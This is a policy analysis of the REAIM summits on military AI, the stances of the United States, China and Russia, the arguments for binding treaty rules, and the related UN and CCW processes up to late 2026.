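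According to Just Security, the United States supports REAIM less than it did, but has not rejected it in the way it rejects a UN role in governing AI. This seems right on the available evidence, though the difference has had little practical effect so far. The administration has also let the US Political Declaration become inactive, even though that text was voluntary, outside the UN and largely designed by the United States. This suggests a wider reluctance to make joint commitments on military AI, which better drafting by a REAIM host would probably not overcome. Spain kept adding states to its list of endorsers after the summit, so a later US endorsement would be easy to record.

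The American position matters because US forces already use the kind of software the Pathways covers. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that they used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets during the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran between February and April 2026. Humanitarian law and the Pentagon's own policies still apply to such systems while the United States stays out of REAIM, but the country has given no political support to the Pathways' requests for audit trails, incident reports and risk assessments before use.

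### China and the nuclear explanation

China endorsed the Call to Action in 2023 while recommending that states work through the UN, Reuters reported. It had set out its general position in a December 2021 paper on military AI, asking states, and major powers in particular, not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. China sent a government representative to the Seoul summit in 2024 but did not endorse the Blueprint.

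News coverage suggested that the Blueprint's clause on human control over nuclear weapons kept China from endorsing it. One version of AFP's dispatch from Seoul was headlined *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), but the article offers no evidence that the clause was the reason. It reports only that China did not endorse the Blueprint and that the Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately comment. The headline also overstates the Blueprint, which does not ban anything.

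Two later events count against the nuclear explanation. On 16 November 2024, two months after the Seoul summit, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. China was therefore willing to accept the principle publicly, alongside its main rival. In 2026 it declined to endorse the Pathways, which has no nuclear clause, so the clause was probably not its only objection.

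Neither event entirely rules out the explanation. The Lima statement concerned the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the Blueprint's clause also covers every action critical to informing and executing that decision. A government could accept the Lima statement and still want to keep its early-warning and command systems out of an international text. China also abstained in 2025 when the General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems. But that vote is a poor guide to views on the Blueprint, because the United States and the United Kingdom had both endorsed the Blueprint and, according to the United Nations, voted against the resolution. The nuclear clause may have contributed to China's decision in 2024, but it cannot explain the one in 2026.

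China's preference for the UN explains more about why it stopped endorsing REAIM documents, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because China already preferred the UN when it endorsed the Call to Action in 2023. China voted for the 2025 UN resolution, attended the talks in Geneva and supported a new UN process there. It has a formal say in what states adopt at the UN, while the host controls the draft at a REAIM summit.

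The summit texts had become more specific in the meantime. The UN resolutions, like the Call to Action, call for little beyond further discussion. The simplest reading of China's record is that it supports general texts and declines more specific ones, whichever forum produces them, though China has not confirmed this. Its public support for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons seems inconsistent with that reading, since a treaty would be far more demanding than the Blueprint. But Just Security expects China to be cautious in practice about anything that would soon constrain its military advantages.

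China has also used the American absence to its advantage. In Geneva it accused the United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, with no American delegate in the room to reply. By supporting a UN process, China can present itself as the more cooperative power without yet having to change anything.

### Russia: excluded and opposed

The hosts have not invited Russia to any of the three summits, citing its invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine did not attend the summit in The Hague but endorsed the texts of both later summits.

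Russia has criticised REAIM from outside. At the June 2026 talks, Just Security reports, it called the process "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on others. It had argued its case more fully in a UN debate the previous November, covered by UN Transcripts, describing "responsible use" as an exclusively Western approach based on criteria, such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy", that humanitarian law does not contain. It also said it was unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of military AI, which in its view can make weapons more effective and reduce errors.

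Russia's complaint about vocabulary has some merit. Humanitarian law has no rule that a weapon must be "trustworthy", and Mexico, which is not an ally of Russia on this subject, also objected to the sponsors' use of "responsible". But Russia also opposed the participation of academics, civil society and companies, which is the main feature that distinguishes REAIM from ordinary diplomacy. In Geneva it was also "adamantly opposed" to any binding measures, according to Klare.

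Russia says it would accept a dialogue on military AI if the talks were inclusive, ran by consensus and involved all the big powers. It proposes holding them in the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every member state and makes recommendations by consensus. Under that rule, Russia could block any result it disliked. It is also hard to believe the proposal is sincere, because earlier in 2026 the United States opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, so the commission could meet only informally. Just Security calls the proposal perhaps "mischievous".

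There is a reasonable case for keeping Russia out of REAIM. A summit on the responsible use of force would lose credibility, above all with Ukraine, if it gave a platform to a government fighting a war of aggression. An invitation would also be unlikely to win Russia's endorsement, since Russia voted against both the 2024 and 2025 resolutions at the UN, where it has a full seat.

The case for inviting Russia is that the summits can do little about governments' fear of their adversaries if they leave out one of the main ones. Dutch defence minister Brekelmans told Waldersee that Russia and China are "moving very fast" on military AI, and he described governments as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which they want responsible limits but fear falling behind adversaries who accept none. Russia could not veto a REAIM text, since the host writes it and each state decides for itself whether to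 endorse it. Excluding Russia also makes it easier for Moscow to dismiss the summits as a Western club, a complaint some participating states have also made.

Excluding Russia did the hosts little harm in 2023, because the Call to Action was a general statement and Russia would probably have refused it or used the occasion to attack it. The exclusion has become a greater drawback since the Pathways proposed measures such as arrangements for communicating in a crisis. NATO members already have many ways to reach one another in an emergency, and they need such arrangements most with Russia. Governments could pursue them elsewhere, including at the UN, where Russia takes part. Whether to invite Russia to the summit is now largely Kenya's decision.

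## The case for binding rules, and the turn to the United Nations

Critics of the summits object that a government can endorse a REAIM text and then disregard it in its next war without breaking any law. Many want a treaty and have concentrated on autonomous weapons, where talks between governments are furthest along. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign coalition, called on CCW members in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) to start treaty negotiations in November 2026.

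The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) presented its position on these weapons at the summit in The Hague. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* proposes such a treaty in the form of a new CCW protocol with two tiers. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that carry an unacceptable risk of breaching humanitarian law, including unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. They would restrict all others by limiting the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use.

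Such rules would probably let a navy keep a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a ship, provided the crew limited where and for how long it operated automatically. They would ban a drone that searches a town for people who match a sensor profile and kills them. Under the REAIM texts, a government could try to defend either weapon by arguing that the human role was appropriate in the circumstances.

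The ICRC also argues that binding rules would help developers, who would know in advance what the law allows and could avoid costly redesigns. When Knapen announced the Dutch conference in 2021, he wanted a level playing field for companies. A treaty would serve that aim better than a non-binding text, which foreign competitors may ignore.

The ICRC cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers as evidence that treaties work. It also disputes the claim that new technology makes war more humane, pointing to widespread devastation in today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts. That devastation is a reason to doubt the claim, but it does not show what the same wars would have been like without the technology.

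### Binding law and its limits

The hosts' objections to a treaty concerned speed and scope. Another drawback is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and members can leave. In December 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* mentioned reports that several countries intended to withdraw from the landmine convention, one of the ICRC's examples.

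Even so, breaking a treaty has consequences that ignoring a REAIM text does not. Other governments can call the act unlawful, and a court may be able to hear a case. A military lawyer can tell a commander that an order is illegal, which carries more weight than saying it conflicts with a summit document.

Critics are right that REAIM's wording is hedged. *Pathways to Action* (2026) recommends that governments "consider" risk assessments and keep human involvement "appropriate". But a treaty might contain such words too. Humanitarian law already requires attackers to take "feasible" precautions, and the CCW expert group's draft contained the phrase "context-appropriate". The ICRC's limits on targets, area and duration are more useful than these terms because investigators could check afterwards whether a weapon had exceeded them.

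### Human rights and the data behind the weapons

Human rights groups also object that diplomats discuss military AI almost entirely in terms of humanitarian law. Chantal Joris of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, makes this case with Siatitsa and Falchetta of Privacy International in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*. The paper criticises the UN talks of June 2026 for treating data as a neutral input, even though military systems routinely use biometric information, facial recognition results, and patterns of movement and communication that come from mass surveillance.

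Suppose an army draws up a target list using face scans that it took years earlier while registering refugees. Humanitarian law determines whether the army may attack someone on the list. Human rights law applies from the moment the army takes the scans, and requires it to have a legal basis and a genuine need for them. A government that considers only the attack will miss any violation in how the army collected the scans.

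Joris and colleagues also warn that talk of "responsible" and "ethical" use may distract governments from human rights obligations that already bind them. They were writing about the UN, but the warning applies at least as well to REAIM, which has "responsible" in its name. The hosts can answer that the Blueprint requires compliance with international law, which includes human rights law, and that the UN resolution they sponsored in 2025 names human rights law. India's objection to those references shows that including them can provoke diplomatic opposition. However, the references do not specify which data a defence ministry may collect.

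The three authors suggest building on existing rules for civilian AI, citing the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, and a 2024 General Assembly resolution against using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. All three texts exclude military AI. These exclusions support the authors' complaint that governments treat the military as an exception, but they also mean that governments would have to reverse a deliberate choice before the rules could apply to armed forces.

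### Companies as advisers

REAIM gives companies a voice in discussions about rules for their own products. In SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun describe how this can lead to regulatory capture, in which industry's participation turns into undue influence over policies, norms and standards. They do not want to exclude companies, whose technical knowledge governments need.

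Governments have replied that decisions on governance should remain "the sole prerogative of states". Blanchard and Bruun think formal control is not enough, because officials also need the knowledge to judge what companies tell them and the authority to set the terms on which companies take part. A ministry with no engineers of its own, for example, has to take a supplier's word that its targeting software would become too slow if it recorded every recommendation.

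Many governments had their own reasons to avoid firm duties, so the soft wording of the REAIM texts is not in itself a sign of capture by industry. A company has little to gain from weakening a document it is free to ignore. The risk of capture is greater at the next stage, when ministries write voluntary principles into contracts, as SIPRI recommends. A supplier that helped define "adequate testing" at a summit could then benefit from a definition that is easy to meet.

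Joris and colleagues saw almost the opposite problem at the UN talks, where most of the big technology companies that supply armed forces did not take an active part and delegates said little about the companies' responsibilities. The two criticisms are compatible because REAIM has brought companies in mainly to advise and show their products, whereas the human rights groups want governments to regulate them.

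### Ukraine, Gaza and Iran

Stop Killer Robots bases its appeal on current or recent wars, saying that armed forces are now deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine and that reports have linked other military AI to serious harm to civilians in Israel's operations in Gaza and American operations in Iran. It is uncertain how widely autonomous weapons are used. The ICRC says they are "spreading fast", while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reported that activists knew of only select instances and that widespread use had not begun.

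US forces used the Maven Smart System in Iran. If people decided on each attack, it was a decision-support system, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered it. Stop Killer Robots also separates its Gaza and Iran examples from autonomous weapons, so two of its three examples may fall outside the treaty it is asking for. This supports the hosts' view that governments need to discuss more than autonomous weapons.

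The war with Iran is also awkward for the hosts, because the United States had endorsed both the Call to Action and the Blueprint before it began, and neither text gave outsiders a way to find out how carefully American officers checked Maven's suggestions. To establish whether Maven contributed to a particular civilian death, an investigator would need to know what the software recommended, how long the officer considered the recommendation and whether the strike would have happened anyway. An audit trail like the one in the Pathways could show the first two, but only if the armed force kept one and let the investigator see it.

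Speakers at the summit in A Coruña disagreed about how closely people should be involved in such decisions. González (2026) reported in *Robles defends the military use of Artificial Intelligence with an “ethical component”* that Spain's chief of the defence staff said AI "must be an enabler, not a substitute for human responsibility". According to Ermert, another speaker, Jeroen van der Vlugt, called the rule of keeping a "human in the loop" outdated. Both were speaking about military AI in general, not about particular strikes.

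Klare reports that at the UN talks in June, after the airstrikes on Iran, many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed judgement and increase the danger of errors and escalation. The ICRC shares the concern about speed and adds that AI systems are particularly likely to fail in combat because opponents may deceive them or tamper with their data.

### Has endorsement changed national policy?

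A new strategy or review procedure that follows a summit is weak evidence that endorsement changed anything. NATO members had adopted their own principles before the first summit, and many would probably have developed them further without REAIM. The African officials who credited the process with new national strategies were talking about the regional consultations, which governments could join without endorsing anything.

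The Pathways should make the question easier to study. A researcher could compare endorsing states with similar states that stayed out, such as Finland with Estonia, and see which name a focal point or publish their methods of legal review. Audit trails and risk assessments would be much harder to compare, since ministries may keep them secret. Even a clear difference would leave some doubt about whether endorsement caused it, because governments that already planned to take these steps would find it easiest to endorse the text.

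### Three resolutions at the UN

In October 2024, a month after the Seoul summit, the Dutch representative told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that it was "also time" to bring the subject to the UN (Government of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C*). Every UN member has a vote there, and no host government chooses whom to invite. The move therefore addressed some of the complaints about REAIM without ending the summits.

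The Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI, 79/239, on 24 December 2024. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office, member states affirmed that international law applies at every stage of an AI system's life. They also asked the Secretary-General for a report on the opportunities and challenges for peace and security. His report, A/80/78, focuses on uses other than autonomous weapons, leaving those to the CCW. An annex contains the views of governments, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and companies.

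The Netherlands and South Korea then proposed a meeting to discuss the report, which the Dutch government described as a "shared baseline" in *UNGA 1C80*. In December 2025, the Assembly agreed in resolution 80/58 to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva. According to UNODA, it opened them to academics, civil society and industry as well as states, so the sponsors kept part of the REAIM format.

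| Resolution | Votes for, against and abstaining | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 79/239 (2024) | 165–2–6 in committee; 159–2–5 in the full Assembly | Report by the Secretary-General |
| 80/58 (2025) | 167–5–5 in the full Assembly | Three-day exchange in Geneva, June 2026 |
| Third resolution (2026) | 171 in favour in committee | "Structured dialogue" |

Only North Korea and Russia opposed the first resolution in committee. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in opposing the second, while Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. The sponsors have kept very broad support but lost that of the United States, whose armed forces matter most to the subject. The source for the 2024 committee vote is the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, and the source for the Assembly vote is HCSS.

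The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. In thirteen sessions, participants discussed topics from the definition of military AI to its links with cyber operations and with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They had one hour for existing and emerging proposals for rules, according to Joris and colleagues. The options they considered ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of these options, though most wanted to keep talking.

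Many states favoured an open-ended working group, a UN body that any member state can join. Some of them told the meeting that the group should stick to specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, Just Security reports. The UN would then be discussing much of what the Pathways covers. On the last day, UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva, a permanent base for work on the subject whatever governments decide.

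On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved the third resolution, with 171 states in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The meetings are due to begin in Geneva in 2027, four years after the first REAIM summit, and continue there in 2028. SIPRI expects states to use them to discuss what policy outcomes they want.

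A "structured dialogue" sounds looser than the working group that many states had wanted. Timing may partly explain the choice. The committee voted three weeks before the CCW was to decide the future of its talks on autonomous weapons, and Just Security had predicted that many states would wait for that decision before committing to a new process.

### The CCW puts off a decision until 2028

The CCW expert group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, as SIPRI quotes it, was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, updated a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

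Treaty supporters hoped the CCW's review conference in November would turn this work into negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting them. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed opening negotiations. Instead, on 21 November, the conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028, without committing to binding rules.

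*‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (CNA, 2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers, including the United States as well as Russia. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

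Nakamitsu has a point, because the talks could have ended and the draft been abandoned. But the members have put off the question of legal force, on which they disagree most, and the consensus rule that let a few states block negotiations in 2026 will still apply in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the CCW, as governments did when they banned landmines and cluster munitions. They would probably get stronger rules, but without the main military powers taking part.

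### Does REAIM help or hinder a treaty?

The hosts see the forums as complementary. HCSS, which runs the secretariat of GC REAIM, argues that with good coordination they can "reinforce rather than duplicate each other", and it cites the first UN resolution as an example. The two governments behind the summits also wrote that resolution, which is good evidence that REAIM led to wider talks on military AI, but not that it has brought a treaty on autonomous weapons any closer.

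The opposite view is that the summits take up time and political attention that a treaty needs. Just Security warns the sponsors about "process fatigue", as diplomats already follow UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space. The burden is heaviest for small delegations, where one official may cover the CCW, the General Assembly and REAIM. But the CCW talks had run for years before the first summit, and their main obstacles, the consensus rule and opposition from major military powers, have nothing to do with REAIM.

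Governments also do not seem to treat REAIM as a substitute for a treaty. Four of the seven that proposed negotiations in November (Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama) had endorsed the Pathways. In 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons that looked ahead to negotiations. It received 164 votes in favour, only three fewer than the hosts' resolution. The gap was wider in 2026, when 163 states supported the autonomous weapons text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Even so, most governments back both efforts.

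The wording of the summit texts may be a bigger problem for treaty supporters than the time the summits take. The Pathways leaves out the Blueprint's phrase about human control over the use of force, which the ICRC and many campaigners want in a treaty. A government that opposes strict rules could cite the Pathways in the CCW as evidence of what 45 states now consider sufficient. The endorsing states could reply that the Blueprint still stands, but their reply would be stronger if the Nairobi text restored the phrase.
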